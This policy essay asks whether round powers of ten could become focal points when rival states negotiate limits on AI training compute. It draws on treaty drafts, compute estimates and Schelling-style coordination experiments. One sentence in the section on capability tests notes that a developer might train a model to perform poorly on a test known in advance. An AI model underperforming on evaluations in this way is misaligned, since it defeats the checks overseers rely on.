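# Powers of ten as focal points for negotiated limits on AI training compute

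## Compute limits and the problem of choosing a number

A compute limit is a rule that attaches a legal consequence to the amount of calculation used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The European Union has one in its AI Act of 2024, and several research groups have drafted international agreements that would go further and forbid the largest training runs. The drafters nearly always write the limit as a power of ten, such as 10^24 or 10^26 operations. If rival states negotiated such a limit, they would have to agree on one number from a very wide range. It is unclear whether they would agree more easily on a round power of ten or on something else, such as the size of a well-known model or a freeze at today's level.

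### Operations, speed and totals

Training a model takes an enormous number of small arithmetic steps called floating-point operations, or FLOP (floating-point is a format computers use to store numbers with a decimal point). A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a whole cluster. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s then corresponds to the car's speed. The two are easy to confuse in this literature because some authors write FLOPs for the total and FLOPS for the speed.

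These totals are written in scientific notation. 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, 2 × 10^26 (or 2e26) is twice that, and each increase of one in the exponent is an order of magnitude, a factor of ten. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an A100, an Nvidia chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Ten thousand of them would need roughly a year to reach 10^26, and longer in practice, because chips in a large cluster rarely all work at full speed. Newer facilities are far faster. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculates that the largest site in December 2025 could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, more than twenty times a month.

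At a fixed rental price, the cost of computing rises tenfold with each power of ten. Using a price that they call optimistic, Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, and for 10^26 FLOP about $70 million. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost about $490 million to train and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

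Two states could agree on a limit of 10^25 and still disagree about what counts as training. After the main run, or pre-training, developers adjust a model further, for instance by fine-tuning it on examples from a particular field. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because when they wrote, the later stages usually used around 1% as much compute, and because other developers repeat those stages many times on the same model. The AI Act counts every activity before release that is meant to improve the model, including the production of synthetic data.

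### Why drafters limit compute and not capability

A model's danger depends on what it can do, and the amount of compute used to train it is at best a clue to that. Drafters nevertheless use compute because a treaty needs a quantity that both sides can know in time and can check. Developers calculate the total for a large run from the model's design and the amount of data before training begins. Afterwards, an outsider can compare that figure with records of how many chips ran for how long, which cloud companies already keep for billing. Heim and Koessler stress that this check need not expose the model's design or its training data, an important advantage when the parties are rivals.

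Capability tests do badly on these points. A developer can run them reliably only once the model exists. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that evaluators have no standard method, and a small difference in method could decide whether a model falls under a rule. A test can show that a model has an ability but can hardly prove that it lacks one, and a developer might train a model to do poorly on a test known in advance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which calls for a mechanism to halt large training runs worldwide, adds that tests for known dangers miss unknown ones.

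More training compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk, but each of these links is loose. Heim and Koessler conclude that training compute is only a very crude proxy for risk. They would use it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and would base most of the safety measures on that closer look. A treaty that forbade all training above a certain amount of compute would rely on the proxy more than they recommend. Algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods and data that lets developers reach a given ability with less compute, also raises the level of ability that a fixed limit allows.

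There is still interest in measuring the models themselves. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human ability, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026). One measure it suggested is perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. The limits would be commitments among companies, and someone would still have to choose a number for a perplexity limit.

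### Reporting thresholds and compute caps

The same number can serve as a reporting threshold or a compute cap. A reporting threshold is a compute level above which developers may still train but take on duties, such as notifying an authority. A compute cap forbids training above a given level. The AI Act sets a reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which a developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, deal with systemic risks and report serious incidents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of rule in a draft for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

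The difference between a reporting threshold and a cap matters a great deal in bargaining. A developer just above a reporting threshold has to complete paperwork and tests, while a cap would prevent the developer from training the model at all. Heim and Koessler reason that, all else being equal, stricter requirements should start at higher levels of compute. Yet the cap that Scher and colleagues propose is one-tenth of the EU's reporting threshold, because they want to stop the advance towards superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task) and the EU wants to supervise an industry. The use of a figure in domestic law is therefore weak evidence that any state would accept the same figure as a cap.

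### A wide range and no natural line

Suppose that two rival states both prefer some limit to none. One would accept any cap between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, the other any cap between 10^25 and 10^27. Caps from 10^25 to 10^26 then lie in the zone of possible agreement, the range of outcomes that every party prefers to having no agreement. Within that zone, one state may prefer a higher cap and the other a lower one. The example is invented, but *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals with caps across the same range, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

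The technical evidence does not settle what the limit should be. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, and they suggest a low cap as a precaution. Past models do not reveal an obvious threshold either. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that skill at arithmetic seemed to appear suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP during the development of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Researchers saw similar jumps on other tasks at other compute levels, and some of their colleagues think the jumps come from how the tests are scored. There is no agreed way to weigh the many harmless models that a low limit will catch against the dangerous ones that a high limit will miss.

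When reasons don't settle a choice, people may still converge on a conspicuous option. A focal point is an outcome that each party expects the other to expect, because it stands out as the obvious choice. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station and cannot phone will probably both walk to the big clock, although any bench would do. If the station had four identical clocks, they would help much less. In the terminology that grew out of the economist Thomas Schelling's work, an outcome that stands out has salience. Several outcomes can be salient at once, but an outcome is a focal point only if it is the only one that stands out.

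### The candidates

Five sorts of limit might serve as the clock.

- A power of ten is short, easy to remember and already familiar from legislation. The trouble is that 10^24, 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 are all equally round, so roundness helps most when only one of them lies in the zone of possible agreement.
- A frontier-model limit sets the cap at the training compute of a named existing model, so that the rule amounts to "nothing bigger than GPT-4". Some proposals for domestic rules already place their thresholds at the level of current models. Both sides would have to believe the same figure for the model they named.
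- Under a freeze, each party may not go beyond the level it has reached on a stated date. Negotiators then have to choose a date, and whoever is ahead on that date stays ahead.
- A count of chips limits the hardware. Scher and colleagues would allow no more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities, and Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss quotas on chip production. Such a rule bounds the speed of a cluster, and the total then depends on how long the owner lets it run.
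- A total ban would forbid the pursuit of superintelligence altogether. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a call for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely, together with strong public support. "None" is about as conspicuous as a limit can be. But Scher and colleagues, who set out to describe what this prohibition would look like in practice, needed a FLOP figure to define it, and with the figure the old problem came back.

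### Reference models on a logarithmic line

The totals differ by such large factors that it is easier to compare them by exponent, on a scale where an increase of 1 means ten times as much compute. GPT-4, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, is at 25.3 on this scale, since 10^25.3 is roughly 2 × 10^25.

| Point on the line | Training compute (FLOP) | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Power of ten | 10^24 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China, 2024) | about 3 × 10^24 | 24.5 |
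| Power of ten | 10^25 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 (United States, 2023) | about 2 × 10^25 | 25.3 |
| Power of ten | 10^26 | 26.0 |
| Grok 4 (United States, 2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | 26.7 |
| Power of ten | 10^27 | 27.0 |

Grok 4 used about 170 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3, a difference of 2.2 orders of magnitude. Neither of these models nor GPT-4 used an amount equal to a power of ten, so a limit based on a frontier model would differ from one set at a round number. Rounding Grok 4's compute up to 10^27 would permit runs twice as large, while rounding GPT-4's down to 10^25 would prohibit repeating a run that OpenAI finished before the spring of 2023.

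These figures are all estimates, and a negotiator could exploit their margins of error. Epoch AI derives its value for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25, from the hardware and the length of the run, and labels it "low-precision". For DeepSeek-V3, the nearest published comparison in the treaty literature is Scher and colleagues' figure of about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model the company built on it. Grok 4 is the largest training run known to Epoch AI. The compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which is a step of 0.7 along the line each year, so models newer than Grok 4 may well be further to the right. The first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 was Grok-3, in February 2025. Based on the trend at the time, it expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

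### The state of diplomacy

As of early December 2026, no states had negotiated a limit on training compute. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist, and recent diplomacy has dealt with other things. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries agreed in September to a dialogue on what Washington calls "super intelligence", which was to meet by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the talks included this understanding.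 Trump has also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

Britain has the most ambitious current plan. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on an AI compact during the British presidency in 2027. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, his principles include control, transparency and independent verification, but no figure for compute. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) notes that he needs support from Washington and Beijing. Citing interviews by Politico, Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* reports that few people know what form the compact would take and that private talks are likely to come first.

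## The theory of how a number comes to stand out

The theory of focal points began with the problem of people who need to agree but cannot talk to each other. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) imagined two parachutists who land in unfamiliar country and have to meet quickly to be rescued. Each has a map and knows the other has one too, but neither knows where the other landed.

A parachutist trying to meet his partner gains little by asking where people usually go. He wants to be where she will look for him, she will look where she thinks he expects her to look, and so on without end. This reasoning never settles on a place. The two can settle on one if the map has a feature that both notice and that each trusts the other to notice. Schelling held that any feature will do once both recognise it as the answer, and that finding it may depend on imagination more than logic.

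The economist Roger Myerson describes the problem in terms of Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Every spot on the parachutists' map is an equilibrium, because a parachutist who expects to find the other there should go there too. Similarly, a government that is certain its rival will accept a cap of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and nothing else, and that prefers this cap to no agreement, should accept it. The same is true of 10^25 or 7.4 × 10^25. The payoffs rule out only the caps that one side would refuse. According to Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, anything in the players' surroundings or history that draws their attention to one equilibrium can lead them to expect it, which makes it rational to play it. Later, the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten looked for a rule that would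 pick one equilibrium from the payoffs alone. Schelling replied that such a rule, like any other convention, would hold only once everyone accepted it.

### Houses and crossroads

Most clues that work are prominent, but Schelling thought it just as essential that they be unique, and he tried out different maps to show why. Most people went to the house on a map with one house and many crossroads, and to the crossroads on a map with many houses and one crossroads. On one of the maps with a single house, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one and met nobody. If a map has three similar houses, two people who both head for a house have only one chance in three of meeting, even if houses catch the eye more than anything else on the map. Once they realise this, they may look for something else. These trials were small and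 informal, and Schelling called his sample unscientific.

What stands out also depends on who is looking. Two people trying to find each other on a circular plain may well walk to its centre. If the plain has an irregular outline, only people with mathematical training would think of meeting at its centre of gravity, and they would go there only if they knew their partner had the same training. Compute negotiators also differ in training. An engineer reads 10^25 and 10^26 as very different amounts, but they look almost alike to a minister who does not work with exponents, and the name of a famous model may mean much more to that minister than either number.

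### From silence to open bargaining

The parachutists cannot communicate, while diplomats can talk for months, so the example seems irrelevant to diplomacy. Schelling first gave the parachutists a conflict of interest by supposing that they dislike walking. If the map has one obvious meeting place, whoever landed nearer to it has the shorter walk. The other has to walk farther because he cannot propose a different spot, even if neither of them thinks the result is fair.

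He then argued that expectations remain a problem even when the two sides can talk. For any outcome in the zone of possible agreement, at least one side would have retreated from it under pressure, and the other side often knows this. Neither therefore has much basis for insisting on that outcome or for expecting the other to insist. The bargaining can end only at a point from which neither side expects the other to retreat. A conspicuous point can serve because a negotiator who stops there can answer further pressure with "If not here, where?" Someone who has demanded 60% can fall back to 50% and hold, but if he falls back to 49%, his opponent will expect him to keep sliding.

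Round numbers provide many such stopping places. In Schelling's smallest example, a car salesman who quotes a "rock-bottom" price of $2,507.63 is all but begging the customer to knock off the $7.63. In a larger example, governments considered many formulas for their contributions to the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration, an aid agency of the 1940s, and settled on a flat 1% of gross national product. The United States had favoured that formula, so American influence may explain the result as well as roundness does. Schelling conceded the point, but thought it perhaps helped his example as much as it hurt it.

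He did not claim that negotiators who talk will reach exactly the same outcome as those who cannot. His case rests on two observations. Real negotiations often end on suspiciously simple terms, and people who cannot communicate can also settle on such terms. The inference is plausible but not conclusive, because simple terms are also easier to write down, explain at home and check, and negotiators might prefer them for those reasons alone.

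Another part of Schelling's argument is a problem for any numerical limit. He concluded that when two sides reach an agreement tacitly or through patchy communication, its terms must differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. In the Second World War, for example, both sides could recognise "no gas" as a rule without discussing it, while "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. By this standard a total ban on the pursuit of superintelligence is a strong candidate, and so is a freeze, since "no further than today" differs in kind from "a little further". Schelling also noted the strong attraction of the status quo ante, the position before the dispute. A cap of 10^25 FLOP differs from one of 2 × 10^25 only in degree. Open negotiation makes the requirement less strict, because delegates can explain to each other what they mean by a number,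 but the theory still gives the round number no automatic advantage over the alternatives.

Preparations for formal talks can also affect which number stands out. Schelling observed that a committee on sharing costs is already constrained by whether its terms of reference speak of "dues" or "taxes", and by which national statistics its staff have prepared. Similarly, delegates negotiating a compute limit will probably argue over powers of ten if their briefing paper plots models on a chart with a gridline at each one, and over multiples of GPT-4's training compute if the paper uses those instead. A negotiator who dislikes the obvious answer can try to make it less obvious, for example by introducing rival definitions until nothing stands out.

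### Neighbouring powers of ten

Powers of ten have advantages as stopping places. There are few of them, and anyone who can read one can read them all. A government that has retreated from 10^25 to 10^26 can argue for holding there because the next stop would be ten times higher, which is a better reason than any it could offer at 4 × 10^25. But no power of ten stands out from the others, so two parties who agree to choose one still have to settle which.

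A round number can stand out even when others are just as round, if it is the only one that all parties could accept. *Focal Points in Negotiation* (Schuessler and van der Rijt, 2019), a collection of studies by philosophers and negotiation scholars, gives an example from the European Union's budget for 2007 to 2013. Six member states demanded that contributions not exceed 1% of national income. The figures on which all members could have agreed probably lay between 0.9% and 1.23%. Two per cent is just as round as one, but it was far outside that range, and 1% was the only whole number within it.

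Powers of ten are one order of magnitude apart, so the chance that the zone of possible agreement contains exactly one depends on the zone's width. If the zone could begin anywhere on a logarithmic scale with equal probability, a zone half an order of magnitude wide is as likely to contain one power of ten as none. A zone one and a half orders wide is equally likely to contain one or two, and a zone two or more orders wide always contains at least two. Roundness therefore works best when the zone is about one order of magnitude wide. Each government must also have some idea of where the zone lies, which is hard because negotiators usually hide how far they would go.

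The two invented states of the previous section show how this can go wrong. Their zone ran from 10^25 to 10^26, and the state that wants a low cap will find 10^25 as obvious as the other finds 10^26. Splitting the difference is a common way out of such a deadlock, but the midpoint depends on whether the states average the FLOP figures or the exponents. Averaging the FLOP figures gives 5.5 × 10^25, while averaging the exponents gives 10^25.5, or about 3.2 × 10^25. If the offers are 10^24 and 10^26, averaging the exponents gives 10^25, and a power of ten becomes the natural compromise. Averaging those offers in FLOP would give about 5 × 10^25.

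So something other than roundness usually has to choose among the powers. Schelling's book suggests several things that could:

- Precedent. He thought that earlier settlements influence later ones far more than their logical relevance warrants. The EU's reporting threshold might single out 10^25 in this way, although it is no cap.
- The first offer. In one of his games a player names an option just before the organiser forbids further communication, and most players then settle on it, since no other proposal exists.
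- A mediator or a fact-finding report. Either can turn one figure out of many into the figure on the table.

The published proposals already contain caps from 10^24 to 10^27, so none of these clues singles out one number as clearly as it would in a game. Some powers might stand out slightly more because they have their own names. In English, 10^24 is a septillion and 10^27 is an octillion, while 10^25 and 10^26 are ten septillion and a hundred septillion. Few people use these words, however, and the difference disappears in exponent notation.

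### Does the unit matter?

Whether a limit is a round number depends on the unit, whereas a river stays in the same place whether surveyors measure in miles or kilometres. One petaFLOP/s-day is the computation done in a day at 10^15 FLOP/s, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. A cap of 10^26 FLOP is therefore about 1.16 million petaFLOP/s-days, which is not a round number. Negotiators who thought in petaFLOP/s-days would more likely choose one million. The table shows some limits that would look round to people with other habits. The cost figure uses Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP.

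| A limit that looks round | In FLOP | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 2^86 FLOP, a power of two | 7.7 × 10^25 | 25.9 |
| One million petaFLOP/s-days | 8.6 × 10^25 | 25.9 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^26 | 26.0 |
| Computing worth $100 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | 26.2 |
| One million weeks of an A100 chip at full speed | 1.9 × 10^26 | 26.3 |

These limits lie fairly close together, partly because a day happens to have 86,400 seconds, which is not far from 100,000. In general, changing the unit shifts all the powers of ten, and the nearest one in the new unit can differ from the original limit by up to half an order of magnitude, a factor of about 3.2. Frontier training compute has recently grown about fivefold a year, so that factor equals between eight and nine months of growth.

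The ambiguity would matter in practice only if the parties disagreed about the unit, and there is little sign that they do. The AI Act's threshold, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, and Epoch AI's published estimates all use FLOP. Anyone negotiating training limits will have read documents full of exponents between 24 and 27. FLOP therefore seems settled enough for a power of ten to be recognisable, at least among the European and American specialists who have written most of this material. A Chinese delegation would also have to share the habit of counting in FLOP, and know that its counterparts expect it to. It is still an open question whether fine-tuning counts as training, and whether an operation on short, imprecise numbers counts as much as one on longer numbers. The answers determine which models fall under a cap of 10^26, but they don't affect how round that number is.

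Some landmarks don't depend on shared units. Schelling cites the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison, who asked in 1959 which radio frequency people should monitor for signals from other civilisations. They proposed 1,420 megacycles, the frequency at which hydrogen emits radio waves, because they reasoned that every observer in the universe must know it. The frequency is the same in any units, although the number 1,420 is not round and depends on the length of a second on Earth. A limit tied to GPT-4 is a little like this, because it refers to a particular training run, whose size is the same whether it is expressed in FLOP, chip-weeks or dollars.

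### What each side has to know

The philosopher David Lewis gave the idea a stricter form in his book *Convention* (1969). He wrote that an option must be unique in some way that the people involved will notice, expect each other to notice, and so on. It need not be good, and could even be uniquely bad. Philosophers and game theorists call this kind of shared awareness common knowledge, meaning that A knows something, B knows that A knows it, A knows that B knows that A knows it, and so on without end.

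Lewis's condition of common knowledge separates the candidates rather well. The roundness of 10^26 is close to common knowledge, because all the negotiators count in tens and know that the others do. It is much harder to establish that 10^26 is the only suitable power of ten. With a limit set by a frontier model, everyone has heard of the model, but the two sides may have different estimates of its compute, and each may suspect the other of withholding a better one. A freeze leaves even more doubt about the figure. The rule that each side must stop at its current level is clear, but a state may not know what level its rival has reached.

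Lewis's condition describes a focal point without explaining why anyone should choose it. Van der Rijt, who wrote the theoretical survey in Schuessler and van der Rijt's volume, recounts an objection by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. A player has reason to pick the conspicuous option if the other player will pick it, but the other player is in the same position, so neither can work out by reason alone what the other will do. There are two main ways to explain why players should choose the focal point.

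In one theory, people reason in a limited number of steps. The simplest player picks whatever comes to mind first. A player one level up works out the best reply to the simplest player, a player at the next level replies to that, and most people stop after a few levels. The economists Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published a version of this in 2004 as the cognitive hierarchy model. In a game where the aim is to match, the best reply to someone who says 10^26 is 10^26, so players at every level give the number that the simplest player thought of first. If officials think this way, they should choose between neighbouring powers by familiarity, which favours the figure that has been in the news most often.

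John Maynard Keynes had described a similar game in the 1930s, a newspaper competition in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will pick as the prettiest. Schelling quoted the passage to disagree with it. Keynes's readers forecast average opinion, whereas Schelling's players look for a rule that leaves only one answer. People who are simply naming a number have various favourites, such as 3, 7 and 13, but when they have to match someone else, they most often choose 1. Schelling explained this by saying that the positive whole numbers have a smallest member but no agreed favourite.

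Team reasoning, the other main explanation, is closer to this search for a rule. Its best-known advocate, Michael Bacharach, started from a game in which two players each choose High or Low. If both choose High, they both win a large prize. If both choose Low, they both win a small one, and if they differ, they win nothing. Almost everyone chooses High, but both matching pairs are Nash equilibria, so a player who asks only "what is best for me, given what the other does?" cannot tell which to choose. Bacharach proposed that people in such a game ask "what should we do?" and carry out their own part. Two compute negotiators who reasoned this way would look for a principle that serves them both by singling out one figure, such as "the only power of ten that our governments could both accept".

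Rival powers hardly think of themselves as a team, and Bacharach accepted that some features of a situation discourage people from thinking as "we". Van der Rijt's partial answer is that the delegates may form a team even if their countries do not, since professional negotiators on both sides want to reach an agreement. This seems plausible for technical delegations that meet for years, but less so for a summit where two presidents settle the figure themselves. The familiar number would have the better chance of being chosen at such a summit.

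### Salient and focal in a negotiation

Academics often use "salient" and "focal" interchangeably. Schuessler, in his chapter of the 2019 volume, reserves "focal" for a point without rivals, because negotiations often contain several options that stand out. By this definition, each power of ten between 10^24 and 10^27 is at most salient, and a negotiator has to work out whether one of them can become focal.

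Schuessler argues that discussion can make an option focal. Suppose two countries are discussing a border and one calls a certain river the natural line. The other may not have thought the river special, but now it knows that its neighbour does, and that its neighbour knows it heard. If nobody proposes a strong alternative, the parties begin to expect agreement on the river, and each further statement in its favour strengthens that expectation. Schuessler calls a point that only some parties find conspicuous "pre-focal". Such a point usually becomes salient to everyone before it becomes focal. Principles and slogans often start out pre-focal, whereas a round number can be salient to everyone from the start because its roundness is obvious.

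Convergence on a focal point is easy to disrupt. Equally salient numbers block one another, so an opponent can promote a second figure just to keep the first from looking inevitable, even with no hope that the second will be accepted. A state that wanted no limit could promote both 10^24 and 10^27 for this reason. Focal solutions are also often second-best for everyone. Negotiators turn to them after their first demands fail, and each may hold out in the hope that the other will give way first. Schuessler suggests that they hold out for less time when they can call the settlement provisional. A provisional settlement would suit a compute cap, because algorithmic progress would force the parties to revisit it anyway.

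Landmarks can also have close alternatives. Jonas Brown and William Zartman, in the same volume, point out that a river contains several possible borders: either bank, the deepest channel, or the middle of the stream at high or low water. President Tubman of Liberia eagerly accepted the right bank of the Cavally River as his border with Ivory Coast, then learned that the right bank is the one on the right when facing downstream, which meant he had given away the whole river. "The training compute of GPT-4" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean the main training run or all the work before release, and OpenAI's internal figure or an outside estimate. The differences could matter more to the parties than the choice of model.

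### Attraction and rounding

Suppose two states sign a treaty that caps training compute at 10^26 FLOP. They might have been looking for a limit somewhere in a wide range and chosen 10^26 because it was conspicuous. Or they might have started with a current model, agreed that the limit should be near the compute used to train it, and rounded up or down to 10^26. The figure would be the same, but in the second case the model's training compute would have mostly determined it.

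Schelling did not write about compute, but he made a relevant distinction between rounding off a figure and being drawn to one. He said his remarks on round numbers would be trivial if they meant only that bargainers round off the last few cents or miles, as with the car salesman's $7.63. He believed that the obvious outcome often does more, and gives bargaining power to whichever side it happens to favour. In the case of the 1% contribution to the relief agency, if Schelling read it correctly, the parties were drawn to the number itself.

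The rounding and attraction accounts are harder to separate for compute than for the car price, because rounding to a power of ten is so coarse. Rounding the salesman's $2,507.63 to the nearest power of ten would have cut the price to $1,000. Ordinary rounding turns Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, into 2 × 10^25. To reach a power of ten, negotiators must then either halve that figure or multiply it by five, and they would do neither merely for tidiness. The rounding account therefore needs some attraction to powers of ten to explain the last step. The attraction account needs something to single out one power among its neighbours, and a current model can do this well, because only one power of ten is the first above GPT-4. Quite possibly both accounts are partly right, and negotiators use a current model to set the approximate size of the limit and roundness to settle the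 exact figure.

Even so, the accounts lead to different expectations about how talks would go.

| What to look for | If powers of ten attract by themselves | If negotiators round from a current model |
|---|---|---|
| Opening offers | Powers of ten from the start | The size of a named model, or a multiple of it |
| Main dispute | Which exponent | Which model, and whether to round up or down |
| Arrival of a much larger model | Little change in the proposed limit | A higher proposed limit |
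| No power of ten that both sides could accept | Deadlock, or a search for another kind of limit | A figure such as 2 × 10^25 |

Timing is the best way to tell rounding from attraction. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, it passes a new power of ten roughly every seventeen months, and negotiators who round from the largest current model should raise their figure about that often. They would have considered 10^25 and 10^26 when starting from GPT-4, and would consider 10^26 and 10^27 when starting from Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. Those who want existing products to remain legal would round up, and those who want to stop the race would round down. If attraction is the stronger force, a figure proposed in 2023 could still be under discussion in 2026, regardless of what companies had trained since.

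Even if a figure lasts, however, its roundness may not be the reason. Drafters may have rounded a model's estimate once and then copied one another, in which case the number lasts mainly because of precedent. Comparing how long round and unround figures last once they have entered a law or a well-known draft would help separate the two explanations. The drafting history of a final agreement would be better evidence than its wording, unless the cap were a figure such as 2 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^26, which would be hard to explain by the attraction of powers of ten.

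## Experiments and market data on salient numbers

In the 1950s, Schelling gave an informal sample of people a puzzle that resembles the choice of a compute cap. Each person had to name an amount of money without consulting the others, and if they all named the same amount, each could have it. Of the 41 people who answered, 38 named a power of ten without being prompted to. The most common answer was $1,000,000, which 12 people chose.

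Almost everyone in the sample chose a power of ten, but they were badly split over which one. Even a person who had said $1,000,000 would have matched only 11 of the other 40. This problem of neighbouring powers arose even though the participants had no conflicting interests and all had a reason to aim high, since a larger number meant a larger prize. Governments choosing between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP have no such shared reason to prefer a higher or lower number.

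Two of the three exceptions were $64 and $64,000, the top prizes on popular American quiz shows. A limit based on a well-known frontier model would rely on the same sort of fame, which attracted very few people here. The comparison slightly understates the appeal of such a limit, however, because nothing in the puzzle would have reminded anyone of a quiz show, whereas treaty delegates would probably have a list of models in front of them.

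Schelling's other number puzzles are weaker evidence that round numbers are focal points. When people could write any positive number, two-fifths wrote 1, which is only technically a power of ten. When they had to circle one of six numbers on a printed list, 7 got slightly more votes than 100, the only power of ten, and 13 came third. Those were also the first three numbers on the list, and together they received 37 of the 41 votes. So people can choose another number over a power of ten because they like it for other reasons or because it comes first on the page.

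### Rivers, letters and taxes

Schelling then gave his players conflicting interests. In the simplest game, two players won money if they both chose heads or both chose tails, but heads paid one of them $3 and the other $2, and tails did the reverse. Sixteen of the 22 players who would earn more from heads chose it, as did 15 of the 22 who would earn less. Schelling was pleased that most of the disadvantaged players chose heads too, but pairs drawn from the two groups would have matched about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins.

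A conspicuous option helps people coordinate much more when there are many alternatives. Schelling asked people to imagine commanding one of two opposing forces on a map. Each commander had to draw the line that his troops would occupy, and the forces would clash if the lines overlapped or left a gap. Fourteen of the 22 commanders on one side and 14 of the 23 on the other drew their line exactly along the river. Those who ignored the river nearly all drew different lines, and only one of their 56 pairings matched. The map also showed several roads, but only one river.

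In Schelling's game about the first offer, two players had to match on one of five letters. One player proposed R, which suited him best, without knowing what the other preferred, and the organiser then imposed silence. In the end, 5 of the 8 proposers and 8 of the 9 recipients chose R. These groups are tiny, but the second figure is striking because the recipients gained nothing from R except the chance to match.

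In one of Schelling's bargaining games, two players had to divide $16 that one had lost and the other had found. The owner had offered a reward of $2, and the finder had demanded half. A mediator suggested to each that a two-to-one split would be reasonable, rounded it to $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, and then left. All 15 people who played the game wrote down those amounts. An exact two-to-one split would have been $10.67 and $5.33, so the rounding moved only 33 cents, and $5 was also the midpoint between the two opening positions. The players could therefore have come very close to the same round numbers by following the mediator's ratio or the midpoint.

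Schelling's tax game is perhaps the most useful for understanding technical talks. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to raise $25 in tax between them. Each wrote down a share, and if the shares fell short, each had to pay the full $25. Most people divided the bill in proportion to income, at $10 and $15. This was the choice of 7 of the 10 players with the lower income and 5 of the 6 with the higher one. When Schelling added other facts about the two taxpayers, such as family size and spending habits, most players in both positions split the bill equally. With so many facts to choose from, income no longer stood out, and the equal split, the crudest rule, was the only obvious one left.

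Delegates negotiating compute limits would have chip counts, electricity use, model sizes and revenue figures to consider. On this evidence, a formula that tied each state's limit to one of those quantities would do badly against a single limit for all states. Having so many figures could also weaken a subtler argument for a round number, such as "the first power of ten above GPT-4", because it depends on everyone picking out GPT-4 from a long list.

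### Picking and matching

Some of Schelling's groups had fewer than ten members, but later economists repeated the experiments with real payments and comparison groups. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) separated the number that comes to mind first from the number people choose in order to match someone else. According to the American Economic Association's *Can Schelling’s focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017), many people asked only to name a year gave their birth year, and many asked to name an English city gave their home town. When people could earn money by matching an anonymous partner, most chose London and 1990, then the current year.

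These answers suggest how officials might set aside their own habits. A Chinese official may think first of a DeepSeek model and an American of one from OpenAI, but if each is trying to match the other, both will look for the model that is best known everywhere. The winning year was the current one, a choice that nobody has to explain, and a freeze at today's level of compute would use the present in the same way.

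Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, report that many later studies have confirmed that people match far more often than they would by chance, provided they don't care which option they match on. Treaty negotiators care a great deal which option they agree on, so experiments with conflicting interests are more relevant.

### A difference of ten cents

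Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, asked how much conflict it takes to spoil coordination. Players in each pair chose X or Y and received money only if their choices matched. In the version without conflict, either match paid each player $5, and 76% of players chose X. At that rate, two players drawn at random would match 64% of the time.

The experimenters then kept the same labels but changed the payments so that each player earned more from a different option. The higher payment was $5.10, $6 or $10, and the lower one stayed at $5.

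| Payments for a match | Players choosing X | Chance that two players match |
|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 64% |
| $5.10 and $5 | 52% | 38% |
| $6 and $5 | 48% | 46% |
| $10 and $5 | 48% | 47% |

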